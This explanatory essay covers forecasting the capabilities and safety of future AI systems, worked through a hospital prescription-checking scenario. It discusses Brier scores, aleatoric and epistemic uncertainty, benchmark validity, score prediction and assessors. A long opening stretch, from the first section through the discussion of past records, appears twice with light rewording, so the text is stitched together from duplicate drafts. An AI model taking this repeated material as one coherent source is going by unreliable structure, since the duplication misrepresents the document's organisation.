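# Predicting the capabilities and safety of future AI systems in settings that do not yet exist

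## What has to be predicted, and what would count as success

Forecasts of an AI system's capabilities and safety estimate, before the system is in use, how well it will do its work and what harm it may cause. Developers make these forecasts when they decide how large a model to train, regulators when they write rules for models that are still years off, and buyers when they sign long contracts. The methods come from machine learning, statistics, psychological testing and the study of expert judgement, and some work well. Developers can often estimate quite closely how well a planned language model will predict text. Predicting whether that model will give safe advice about a particular patient on a particular ward is much harder.

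Suppose a hospital has to decide in December 2026 whether to rebuild its medication checks around an AI model due at the end of 2028. Today a pharmacist checks every new prescription against the patient's record. Under the plan, the model would check them first and the pharmacist would see only the cases it flags. The hospital has to decide now because of staffing and contracts, but the developer has not trained the model yet. Some of the doctors who will write the prescriptions are still students, and some of the drugs are still in trials. The model will also exchange data with other AI systems that do not exist yet, such as one that drafts the prescriptions. The hospital can get plenty of evidence about the model's predecessors, but it wants to know how often the new model will let a dangerous dose through, and in which cases.

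### The ecosystem and its outcomes

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, offer a vocabulary for this kind of problem. Their basic object is the AI ecosystem, which at time t has four parts:

Eₜ = ⟨Iₜ, Sₜ, Uₜ, Rₜ⟩

I is the set of instances, which are particular cases of a task, such as one prescription to check. S is the set of AI systems, and U is the set of users. R is the set of relations among them, meaning which system handles which case for which user. The hospital's decision is about the ecosystem at the end of 2028, of which the model is only one element.

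V stands for validity, which is how good the outcome is on whatever matters in the case. A forecaster measures it with a validity indicator, an observable outcome chosen to represent it. Zhou and colleagues' examples include a car's safe arrival, the hours a programming assistant saves a firm, and a questionnaire score for how dependent a user has become on a chatbot. For the hospital, a sensible indicator is whether someone stops a dangerous dose before it reaches the patient. This depends on more than the model, because a pharmacist who has seen forty false warnings that morning may dismiss a correct one.

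Expected validity is the average of V over the ecosystem. For a single system, case and user at a time, the formula is

𝕍(p, E) = 𝔼[ ∫ v · p(v | i, s, u) dv ]

where p(v | i, s, u) is the probability of outcome v for instance i, system s and user u. In words: for one such combination, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products, then average the sums over all combinations in proportion to how often they occur. If the outcome is simply success or failure, the result is the success rate.

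That last weighting matters a good deal, because expected validity can change even when the model stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's check succeeds on 99.9% of routine prescriptions and 60% of unusual ones. If 2% of prescriptions are unusual, expected validity is 99.1%. If the hospital opens a transplant unit and the share of unusual prescriptions rises to 10%, expected validity falls to 95.9%, and failures become more than four times as common.

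Predicting validity is different from doing the task. Zhou and colleagues call the task the base problem and the prediction of success the "alt" problem. They call a separate model that makes this prediction an assessor. An assessor doesn't need to predict what the system will do. For example, a passenger wants to know whether a self-driving car will arrive safely, and doesn't need to know when it will brake. This is one reason for some optimism, since safe arrival is usually easier to predict than every movement along the way.

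### Scoring the forecaster

How predictable is an ecosystem? Zhou and colleagues define its unpredictability, ℚ, as follows:

ℚ(p, E, F) = min over p̂ in F of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

F is a family of forecasting methods that can be run within a given limit on data and computing power, and p̂ is one method in it. S is a scoring rule that compares the forecast with the outcome v, where a lower score is better. ℚ is the lowest expected score over the ecosystem that any method in F can reach. Under this definition, unpredictability depends on the forecaster's data and computing power. For example, of six imaginary self-driving cars with the same average success, some become predictable once the forecaster knows how winding the road is, while no simple formula predicts the others.

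A low ℚ alone is not success, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. A buyer wants both high expected validity and low unpredictability, or at least to know in advance the conditions in which a system works well, which Zhou and colleagues call its validity envelope.

The scoring rule S has to be one that a forecaster cannot improve by shading the truth. Statisticians call such rules strictly proper: the expected score is best only when the stated probabilities match the real ones. The best known comes from weather forecasting, where Brier proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For N forecasts, the Brier score is

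B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score. Someone who forecasts 50% every time scores 0.25.

Zhou and colleagues use a coin that lands heads 70% of the time to illustrate why even an ideal forecaster cannot get to zero error. The ideal forecaster knows the coin's bias and gives heads a probability of 0.7 before each toss. The squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the coin lands heads and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it lands tails, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. With log-loss, another proper scoring rule, the same forecast has an average loss of about 0.61.

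Other forecasts for the same coin do worse. Saying 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.25, and so does saying 0.9. Saying "certainly heads" gives 0.30. A little algebra shows the pattern. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The left-hand term is 0.21 for this coin whatever the forecast, and it measures irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty. The right-hand term measures reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, which comes from the forecaster's ignorance of the true chance. It shrinks to zero as f approaches p.

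Calibration is a weaker standard. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Suppose a system succeeds on every adult's prescription and fails on every infant's, and the two are equally common. A forecaster who gives every case a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help staff identify which prescriptions the system will get wrong. Her Brier score is 0.25, while a forecaster who uses the patient's age to predict each outcome with certainty scores 0, which is the best possible score.

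The Brier score has its own weakness, which matters for safety. If a system fails dangerously once in a thousand cases, a forecaster who always says "99.9% safe" has an expected score of 0.000999, and one who always says "certainly safe" gets 0.001. The scores differ by only 0.000001, although the second forecaster has ruled out the risk the hospital is asking about. For rare harms, it therefore makes sense to also look at the failures separately. With log-loss, by contrast, one failure after a forecast of certain safety makes the loss infinite.

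### How firm is the line between chance and ignorance?

The division between chance and missing information is less clear than the coin example suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a toss counts as pure chance only until somebody knows the coin's full physical state. The toss is then partly predictable, and what looked like chance was missing information.

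What counts as unpredictable also depends on the forecasting method. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some error remains no matter how much data there is. One school of statisticians calls that error irreducible because no straight line removes it, while another calls it reducible because a curve would. The framework of Zhou and colleagues does not settle this dispute, but it requires the forecaster to name the family F, so readers can see what "unpredictable" means in a given case.

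When a hospital nurse mistypes a patient's weight, the error looks like bad luck to anyone who has only the prescription, but it may be partly foreseeable to someone who also has the ward's staffing roster. So it helps to ask which data the forecaster had before calling a failure random.

### Systems, users and tasks that are not there yet

So far the forecaster could at least watch the system at work. The fuller version of the framework adds time. It conditions on a history H, which contains all ecosystems up to now together with their past outputs and outcomes, and asks for the probability of validity at a later moment:

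p(Vₜ₊ₕ | H≤ₜ)

The h is the forecast horizon, or how far ahead the forecast reaches. The preprint of the same work, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives rough horizons for several examples. The horizon is close to zero when predicting whether one prompt will draw an unsafe answer from a chatbot. It is somewhat longer for a car journey, and much longer for the test scores of the next large language model or the working hours that an assistant will save a software firm over six months.

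A long horizon often brings a further difficulty, called hypotheticality. A system s is hypothetical when it exists at time t + h but at no time before t, so forecasters have no observations of it. Instead, they describe it by features it shares with older systems, such as the amount of calculation used in training (its compute), the amount of training text and the number of adjustable parameters. They fit a formula relating these features to the outcome in older systems, then use it to predict the outcome for the new one. This can work very well as long as the relation between the features and the outcome stays the same.

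Zhou and colleagues state the condition only for systems, but in the hospital's case it also holds for the rest of the tuple. The past sets of users include no junior doctors of 2028, the past sets of instances include no prescriptions for new drugs, and nobody has observed the link between the checking model and the drafting model. A forecaster can describe these by features too, such as the doctors' years of training or a drug's chemical class. But the forecast then depends on several fitted relations holding at once, in a combination that has never occurred.

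### Why past records cannot settle the matter alone

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a simple example that no amount of data is guaranteed to fix this. The example has an old setting, a new setting, and a hidden switch that is equally likely to be up or down. In the old setting, outcomes are fair coin flips whichever way the switch points. In the new setting, every outcome is a success if the switch is up and a failure if it is down. All the data come from the old setting.

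A million such records from the old setting give no information about the switch, so the best forecast for the new setting stays at 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. A single observation in the new setting reveals the switch and brings the score to zero. The uncertainty is therefore reducible, because knowing the switch would remove it, but more data from the old setting doesn't reduce it. For this reason, Young divides reducible uncertainty into the part that shrinks with more samples from the same source and the part that shrinks only with data from a different source.

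Real wards are not as disconnected as Young's two settings, and a model that checks doses well in one hospital will probably do so in the next. But the hospital can't tell from the old records how much the two have in common. For a future setting, it also has to decide before it can make the one observation that would settle the question. It can run a pilot or a simulation, and probably should, but either is informative only to the extent that it resembles conditions in 2028.

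The trouble also affects systems whose behaviour people know in detail. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease which blood pressure also influences. The AI has learned correctly how often each treatment works for the patients it sees, and observers have complete records. Then it meets patients who take a second drug that holds blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues write down two internal models of the disease that fit the old records equally well. Worked through, their equations give these expected success rates:

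| Patients | Internal model of the AI | Treatment A | Treatment B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the records | either one | 40% | 60% | B |
| On the second drug | model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| On the second drug | model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

Nobody can tell from the records which internal model the AI has, so nobody can tell which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove more generally that if the AI knows its setting has changed, but nothing is known about how, then no record of its past behaviour rules out any decision. They prove this for an AI that understands the old setting perfectly and always picks what it expects to be best, which is close to the most favourable case for an observer.

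Their other theorems show that observations from several settings narrow the range of possible behaviour, as does knowing which variables influence which. Partial information about the new setting can also help. In one variant, observers know that 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% of the old ones. The AI's possible preference between the treatments lies on a scale from −1 to 1, and this knowledge raises the lower limit for one of the two comparisons from −1 to −0.55. That is still not enough to exclude either treatment.

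Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) state in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that when two accounts agree on everything observable but disagree about the thing in question, more observations of the same kind cannot settle which is right. Choosing between them requires either a new kind of evidence or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend. In forecasting, the assumption is about what stays constant. The hospital might assume that errors will keep falling as developers use more compute, or that pharmacists will read flagged cases as carefully in 2028 as they do now. It can check whether either pattern has held so far. I expect the assumption about pharmacists to be less reliable, because a better model gives them fewer reasons to stay alert.

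## What has to be predicted, and what would count as success

People who forecast AI capabilities and safety try to predict, before a system is in use, how well it will do its work and what harm it may cause. Developers make such forecasts when they decide how large a model to train, regulators when they write rules for models that are still years off, and buyers when they sign long contracts. The methods come from machine learning, statistics, psychological testing and the study of expert judgement, and some of them work well. A developer can often estimate quite closely how well a planned language model will predict text, but it is much harder to tell whether that model will give safe advice about a particular patient on a particular ward.

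A hospital might have to decide in December 2026 whether to rebuild its medication checks around an AI model due at the end of 2028. Currently, a pharmacist checks every new prescription against the patient's record. Under the plan, the model would do the first check and the pharmacist would see only the cases it flags. The hospital has to decide this early to arrange staffing and contracts, but the developer has not trained the model yet. Some of the doctors who will write the prescriptions are still students, and some of the drugs are still in trials. The model will also exchange data with other AI systems that do not exist yet, such as one that drafts the prescriptions. The hospital can get plenty of evidence about the model's predecessors, but it wants to know how often the new model will let a dangerous dose through, and in which cases.

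### The ecosystem and its outcomes

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, offer a vocabulary for this kind of problem. Their basic object is the AI ecosystem, which at time t has four parts:

Eₜ = ⟨Iₜ, Sₜ, Uₜ, Rₜ⟩

I is the set of instances, which are particular cases of a task, such as checking one prescription. S is the set of AI systems and U is the set of users. R is the set of relations among them, meaning which system handles which case for which user. The hospital's decision is about the ecosystem at the end of 2028, and the model is only one element of that ecosystem.

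V stands for validity, which is how good the outcome is on whatever matters in the case. To measure it, a forecaster picks an observable outcome, called a validity indicator. Zhou and colleagues' examples include a car's safe arrival, the hours that a programming assistant saves a firm, and a questionnaire score for how dependent a user has become on a chatbot. For the hospital, a sensible indicator is whether someone stops a dangerous dose before it reaches the patient. This depends on more than the model, because a pharmacist who has seen forty false warnings that morning may dismiss a correct one.

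Expected validity is the average of V over the ecosystem. For a single system, case and user at a time, the formula is

𝕍(p, E) = 𝔼[ ∫ v · p(v | i, s, u) dv ]

where p(v | i, s, u) is the probability of outcome v for instance i, system s and user u. In words: for one such combination, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products, then average the sums over all combinations in proportion to how often they occur. If the outcome is simply success or failure, the result is the success rate.

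That last weighting can change expected validity considerably even when the model stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's check succeeds on 99.9% of routine prescriptions and 60% of unusual ones. If 2% of prescriptions are unusual, expected validity is 99.1%. If the hospital opens a transplant unit and the share of unusual prescriptions rises to 10%, expected validity falls to 95.9%, and failures become more than four times as common.

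Predicting validity is a different problem from doing the task. Zhou and colleagues call the task the base problem and the prediction of success the "alt" problem. They call a separate model that makes this prediction an assessor. An assessor doesn't need to predict what the system will do. For example, a passenger wants to know whether a self-driving car will arrive safely, and doesn't need to know when it will brake. This is one reason for some optimism, since whether a journey ends well is usually easier to predict than every movement along the way.

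### Scoring the forecaster

How predictable is an ecosystem? Zhou and colleagues define its unpredictability, ℚ, as follows:

ℚ(p, E, F) = min over p̂ in F of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

F is the family of forecasting methods feasible with a given amount of data and computing power, and p̂ is one of those methods. S is a scoring rule that compares the forecast with the outcome v, where a lower score is better. ℚ is the lowest expected score over the ecosystem that any method in F can reach. Unpredictability therefore depends on the forecaster's resources. For example, among six imaginary self-driving cars with the same average success, some become predictable once the forecaster knows how winding the road is, while no simple formula works for others.

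A low ℚ is not enough for success, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. A buyer wants both high expected validity and low unpredictability, or at least to know in advance the conditions in which a system works well, which Zhou and colleagues call its validity envelope.

The scoring rule S has to be one that a forecaster cannot improve by shading the truth. Statisticians call such rules strictly proper: the expected score is best only when the stated probabilities match the real ones. The best known comes from weather forecasting, where Brier proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For N forecasts, the Brier score is

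B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always forecasts 50% gets 0.25.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The ideal forecaster knows the bias and predicts heads with probability 0.7 before each toss. The squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the coin lands heads and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it lands tails. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is above zero even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Under log-loss, another proper rule, the same forecast has an average loss of about 0.61.

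Other forecasts for the same coin do worse. Saying 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.25, and so does saying 0.9. Saying "certainly heads" gives 0.30. A little algebra shows the pattern. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The left-hand term is the irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which is 0.21 for this coin whatever the forecast. The right-hand term is the reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty. It comes from the forecaster's ignorance of the true chance and disappears as f approaches p.

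Calibration is a weaker standard. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Suppose a system succeeds on every adult's prescription and fails on every infant's, and the two are equally common. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of success in every case is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help staff tell which prescriptions the system will get wrong. Her Brier score is 0.25, while a forecaster who uses the patient's age to predict each outcome gets a perfect score of 0.

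The Brier score barely penalizes forecasters for ruling out rare failures, which is a weakness when assessing safety. If a system fails dangerously once in a thousand cases, a forecaster who always says "99.9% safe" has an expected score of 0.000999, and one who always says "certainly safe" gets 0.001. The scores differ by only one millionth, although the second forecaster has denied the risk the hospital is asking about. For rare harms, it therefore makes sense to look at the failures separately as well. Log-loss, by contrast, becomes infinite after a single failure that was forecast as certainly safe.

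### How firm is the line between chance and ignorance?

The division between chance and missing information is less clear than the coin example suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a toss counts as pure chance only until somebody knows the full physical state of the coin. The toss is then partly predictable, and what looked like chance was missing information.

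What counts as unpredictable also depends on the choice of forecasting method. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some error remains however much data comes in. One school of thought calls that error irreducible because no straight line removes it, while another calls it reducible because a curve would. The framework of Zhou and colleagues requires the forecaster to name the family F, so a reader can see what "unpredictable" means in a given case, though it does not settle this dispute.

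When a nurse at the hospital mistypes a patient's weight, the error looks like bad luck to a forecaster who has only the prescription. A forecaster who also has the ward's staffing roster may be able to partly foresee it. It is therefore worth checking which data the forecaster had before calling a failure random.

### Systems, users and tasks that are not there yet

So far the forecaster could at least watch the system at work. The fuller version of the framework adds time. It conditions on a history H, which contains all ecosystems up to now together with their past outputs and outcomes, and asks for the probability of validity at a later moment:

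p(Vₜ₊ₕ | H≤ₜ)

The h is the forecast horizon, or how far ahead the forecast reaches. The preprint of the same work, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives rough horizons for a set of examples. The horizon is close to zero for predicting whether one prompt will draw an unsafe answer from a chatbot, and somewhat above zero for a car journey. It is far above zero for predicting the test scores of the next large language model, or the working hours that an assistant will save a software firm over six months.

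A long horizon often brings a further difficulty, known in the preprint as hypotheticality. A system s is hypothetical when it belongs to the set of systems at time t + h and to none of the sets before t, so there are no observations of it. Forecasters get round this by describing the system through features it shares with older ones, such as compute (the amount of calculation used in training), the amount of training text and the number of adjustable parameters. They fit a formula relating these features to the outcome in older systems, then use it to estimate the outcome for the new one. This can work very well, as long as the relation between the features and the outcome stays the same.

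The preprint states the condition only for systems, but in the hospital's case it also holds for the rest of the tuple. No past set of users includes the junior doctors of 2028, no past set of instances includes prescriptions for new drugs, and nobody has observed the relation between the checking model and the drafting model. A forecaster can describe these by features too, such as the doctors' years of training or a drug's chemical class. But the forecast then depends on several fitted relations holding at once, in a combination that has never occurred.

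### Why past records cannot settle the matter alone

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data does not always fix this, using an example small enough to check by hand. The example has an old setting, a new setting, and a hidden switch that is equally likely to be up or down. In the old setting, outcomes are fair coin flips whichever way the switch points. In the new setting, every outcome is a success if the switch is up and a failure if it is down. All the records come from the old setting, so they give no information about the switch, however many there are.

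Even a million such records give no information about the switch. As long as the data keep coming from the old setting, the best forecast for the new one stays at 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. A single observation in the new setting reveals the state of the switch and brings the score to zero. The uncertainty is not due to chance, since anyone who knew the state of the switch would have none, but more data from the old setting doesn't reduce it. Young therefore divides reducible uncertainty into the kind that shrinks with more samples from the same source and the kind that shrinks only with data from a different source.

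Real wards have more in common than Young's two settings, so a model that checks doses well in one hospital will probably do so in the next. But the old records don't show how much the two hospitals have in common. For a future setting, the hospital must also decide before it can observe how the model performs there, which is the only observation that would settle the question. It can run a pilot or a simulation first, and probably should, but either is informative only to the extent that it resembles conditions in 2028.

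The trouble also affects systems whose behaviour people know in detail. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease which blood pressure also influences. The AI has learned correctly how often each treatment works for the patients it sees, and observers have complete records. Then it meets patients who take a second drug that holds blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues write down two internal models of the disease that fit the old records equally well. Worked through, their equations give these expected success rates:

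| Patients | Internal model of the AI | Treatment A | Treatment B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the records | either one | 40% | 60% | B |
| On the second drug | model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| On the second drug | model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

Observers can't tell from the records which internal model the AI has, so they can't tell which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove more generally that if the AI learns that its setting has changed, and neither it nor its observers know how, then no record of its past behaviour rules out any decision. They prove this for an AI that perfectly understands the effects of its choices in the old setting and always picks what it expects to be best, which is about the most favourable case for an observer.

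Their other theorems show that observations from several different settings can narrow the range of possible behaviour, as can knowledge of which variables influence which and partial information about the new setting. In one variant, observers know that 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure, against 40% of the old ones. The AI's possible preference between the treatments lies on a scale from −1 to 1, and this knowledge raises the lower limit for one of the two comparisons from −1 to −0.55. That is still not enough to exclude either treatment.

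Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, state the underlying rule that when two accounts agree on everything observable but disagree about the target, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is right. Choosing between them requires either a new kind of evidence or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend. In forecasting, the assumption is about what stays constant. The hospital might assume that errors will keep falling as developers use more compute, or that pharmacists will read flagged cases as carefully in 2028 as they do now. It can check whether such a relation has held so far. The assumption about pharmacists looks shakier, because a better model gives them less reason to stay alert.

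### The validity of a test is something else

Psychologists have long used the word "validity" for a property of tests, and AI researchers have adopted that use. Suppose the developer reports that its model scores 95% on a pharmacy examination. The validity of the test depends on whether the score is good evidence of how well the model checks prescriptions, while the validity of the outcome depends on whether the dangerous dose reached the patient. A test can be valid when the outcome is not, because an excellent test can correctly give a terrible system a low score.

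*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the ability in question. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. Criterion validity, a narrower notion, matters most for forecasting. It is the degree to which a test score agrees with an outside outcome it is meant to indicate, such as the rate of medication errors. The paper gives the example of some benchmarks that borrow questions from a mathematics examination that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score on these benchmarks is poor evidence about arithmetic with large numbers.

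A study with 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The other benchmarks may still be useful, but a buyer often has little evidence for judging what a score implies for their own case.

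Tests of safety seem to be in a worse state than tests of ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks that share a label often ranked the models quite differently. One measure of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, so someone who extrapolates it to the models of 2028 may be forecasting reasoning rather than bias. Desai and colleagues note that two tests may disagree because one is bad, or because "bias" covers several different things and each test measures one of them properly.

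Even a sound test's results do not necessarily hold in other settings. Mukundan and colleagues use "external validity" to mean whether evidence carries over to other people, times and ways of working. Their example is software that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Its accuracy, measured against eye specialists' judgements, is good evidence that it detects the disease, but a clinic needs further evidence from its own site to decide whether the software should guide referrals.

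### From compute to the ward

A forecaster has to take five steps to get from what a developer knows today to an outcome in use. The first goes from compute to how well a model predicts text, the second from there to test scores, the third from present systems to later ones, the fourth from tests to behaviour on real tasks, and the fifth from that behaviour to results among the people and other AI systems around the model. Each step needs its own data and its own assumption about what stays constant. If each step had a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all five were correct would be 59%.

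## Why an average is easier to forecast than the cases behind it

Most published evidence about AI systems consists of averages, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly. The hospital wants to know about individual prescriptions. It could forecast the model's average accurately and still have almost no idea which dangerous doses the model will miss.

### Errors cancel in an average

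Suppose a self-driving car completes 62.5% of its journeys safely, and a forecaster knows this rate but nothing about any particular journey. Her best forecast for each journey is 62.5%. Her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) = 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234, only a little better than the 0.25 she would get by always forecasting 50%.

She can forecast the average over many journeys far more accurately. If the journeys are independent, lucky and unlucky results largely offset each other, and the expected squared error of her forecast falls to p(1 − p)/n for n journeys. With 1,000 journeys, it is 0.000234. Its square root, the standard error, is about 1.5 percentage points, so the average will be between roughly 59.5% and 65.5% about 95 times in 100.

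The journeys may not be independent, though. A single software fault can make many of them fail together, and then the errors cancel less well. If the outcomes of any two journeys have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared error becomes

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If ρ is only 0.01, the standard error for 1,000 journeys rises from 1.5 to 5.1 points, and it would still be 4.8 points with an unlimited number of journeys.

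An error in the estimated rate doesn't average out either. If the true rate is 57.5% and the forecaster says 62.5%, her forecast of the average will be about five points off however many journeys there are. The same error barely affects her score on single journeys, where her expected Brier score is 0.247 and would be 0.244 with the correct rate. To do much better on single journeys, she needs to know how they differ.

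### One average fits many patterns

Zhou and colleagues describe six imaginary cars that all have an expected validity of 62.5% but fail under different conditions. Car A's success depends mainly on how winding the road is, and car B's depends mainly on how foggy the conditions are. A simple formula can predict success for cars C and D, but it needs both variables. No simple formula using those two variables captures when cars E and F succeed, and there may be no pattern at all. The owner of car A can therefore stay off winding roads, but the owner of car F can't tell which journeys to avoid.

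Some invented numbers show how much a single fact about the road can be worth. Suppose a car succeeds on 95% of straight roads and 30% of winding ones, and the two are equally common. Its average is 62.5%. A forecaster who knows the type of road has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 on straight roads and 0.21 on winding ones, or 0.129 overall, against 0.234 for someone who knows only the average. In general, if case i has a chance pᵢ of success and the average chance is p̄,

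p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

For this car, 0.2344 = 0.1288 + 0.1056. The variance term is the part of the error that a forecaster can remove by learning which cases are hard. A car with a 62.5% chance on every road would have the same published score, but its variance term is zero, so the error in forecasting its single journeys stays at 0.234 however much a forecaster learns about the roads.

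### A new setting changes the mix

If both cars move to a region where four in five roads wind, the car with two success rates falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 30% = 43%, while the car with one rate stays at 62.5%. A forecast that reused the old average would be right for one car and almost 20 points too high for the other, and no one could have foreseen the error from the averages alone.

A forecaster who has the separate rates can calculate the new average if she knows the new mix of roads and the rates stay the same. If she doesn't know the mix, she can only say that the average will be between 30% and 95%. The hospital would face the same problem if it opened its transplant unit.

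### Predicting one benchmark score from others

Averages are quite predictable when the mix of cases stays fixed, as it does in a benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then hid some of the scores and tried to predict them.

Their method first puts each percentage score s on a logit scale, log(s/(100 − s)). On this scale a rise from 95% to 97.5% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%, which makes sense because either one roughly halves the odds of failure. After standardizing each benchmark's scores, the method estimates the score of model m on benchmark b as

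overall level + offset for m + offset for b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets account for some models being stronger than others and some benchmarks being easier. The u's are two numbers for the model and the v's are two numbers for the benchmark, all chosen to fit the known scores. Using more than two numbers for each made the predictions worse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed the completed table and found that its main pattern was general capability, which went with higher scores on all 133 benchmarks. A weaker pattern separated benchmarks for long documents and coding from those for web research and competition mathematics.

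The median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points, which is respectable given that repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points and changing the testing software can shift a score by more than 5. The predictions also ordered 84% of model pairs correctly on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs at least five points apart.

In a harder test that was closer to real forecasting, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took each of 27 models, fitted the method only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's own scores and predicted the rest. The typical error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the method's error because the revealed scores count as errors of zero, and with ten revealed there are many zeros. Still, the researchers learned more about a new model from a few of its own scores than from additional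 older models.

Predictions were worse for benchmarks with widely spread scores or few recorded results, and for models with no close match among the others. Whether benchmarks shared a subject made no detectable difference. The researchers also gave the task to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, along with the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when the names of the models and benchmarks were shown and 4.70 when they were hidden, so part of its success may have come from memorized published results.

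A buyer should be careful with an error of 4.6 points near the top of the scale, because a system that is forecast to score 97% but scores 92.4% fails more than twice as often as expected. The method also needs at least one score from the new model, and the hospital's model has none. Even a perfect prediction of the total would not show which questions the model gets wrong.

### Assessors

To improve on the average, a forecaster needs information that differs from case to case. She can ask people which cases look hard, use the system's stated confidence, or train an assessor, which is a model that predicts the system's probability of success on each case. To train one, researchers run the system on many cases and record whether it succeeds on each. They then fit the assessor to predict success from features known beforehand, such as the length of a question or the distance to a goal, and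 apply it to new cases before the system attempts them. The hospital could use such a forecast to send a prescription straight to a pharmacist.

Zhou and colleagues describe an early example from a competition in which AI agents solved navigation tasks in a simulated environment. Forecasting every attempt from the average of all agents gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own average lowered the score to 0.176, adding the size, distance and position of the reward lowered it to 0.154, and using every available feature lowered it to 0.148. Most of the improvement came from knowing the agent's own record, which a forecaster lacks when the system does not exist yet.

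A system's own confidence can predict its success on a case better than an assessor can. On data-reformatting tasks, the confidence of four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had Brier scores between 0.096 and 0.122, while an assessor's were between 0.125 and 0.144 (lower is better). But the user has to run the system on the case first to get its confidence. That confidence is also not always well calibrated, and training on human preferences has made the calibration of some models worse.

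### ADeLe: describing what each case demands

An assessor trained on superficial features may be useless when the tasks change. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to find features that keep their meaning from one task to another. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. Ratings run from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. For instance, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved could rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

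A language model rates each question's demands using written rubrics, and the researchers checked a sample of the ratings against human judgements. They had 16,108 questions rated, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, then ran 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on them. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In their simplest illustration, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The forecast is failure, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2.

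The forecasts came from a separate assessor trained for each of the 15 models. Each assessor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer.

The researchers used a statistic called AUROC to measure discrimination, which is how well an assessor separates successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that the assessor gave a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation scores 1. A forecaster who uses only the average gives every question the same chance, so every pair is a tie and the score is 0.5.

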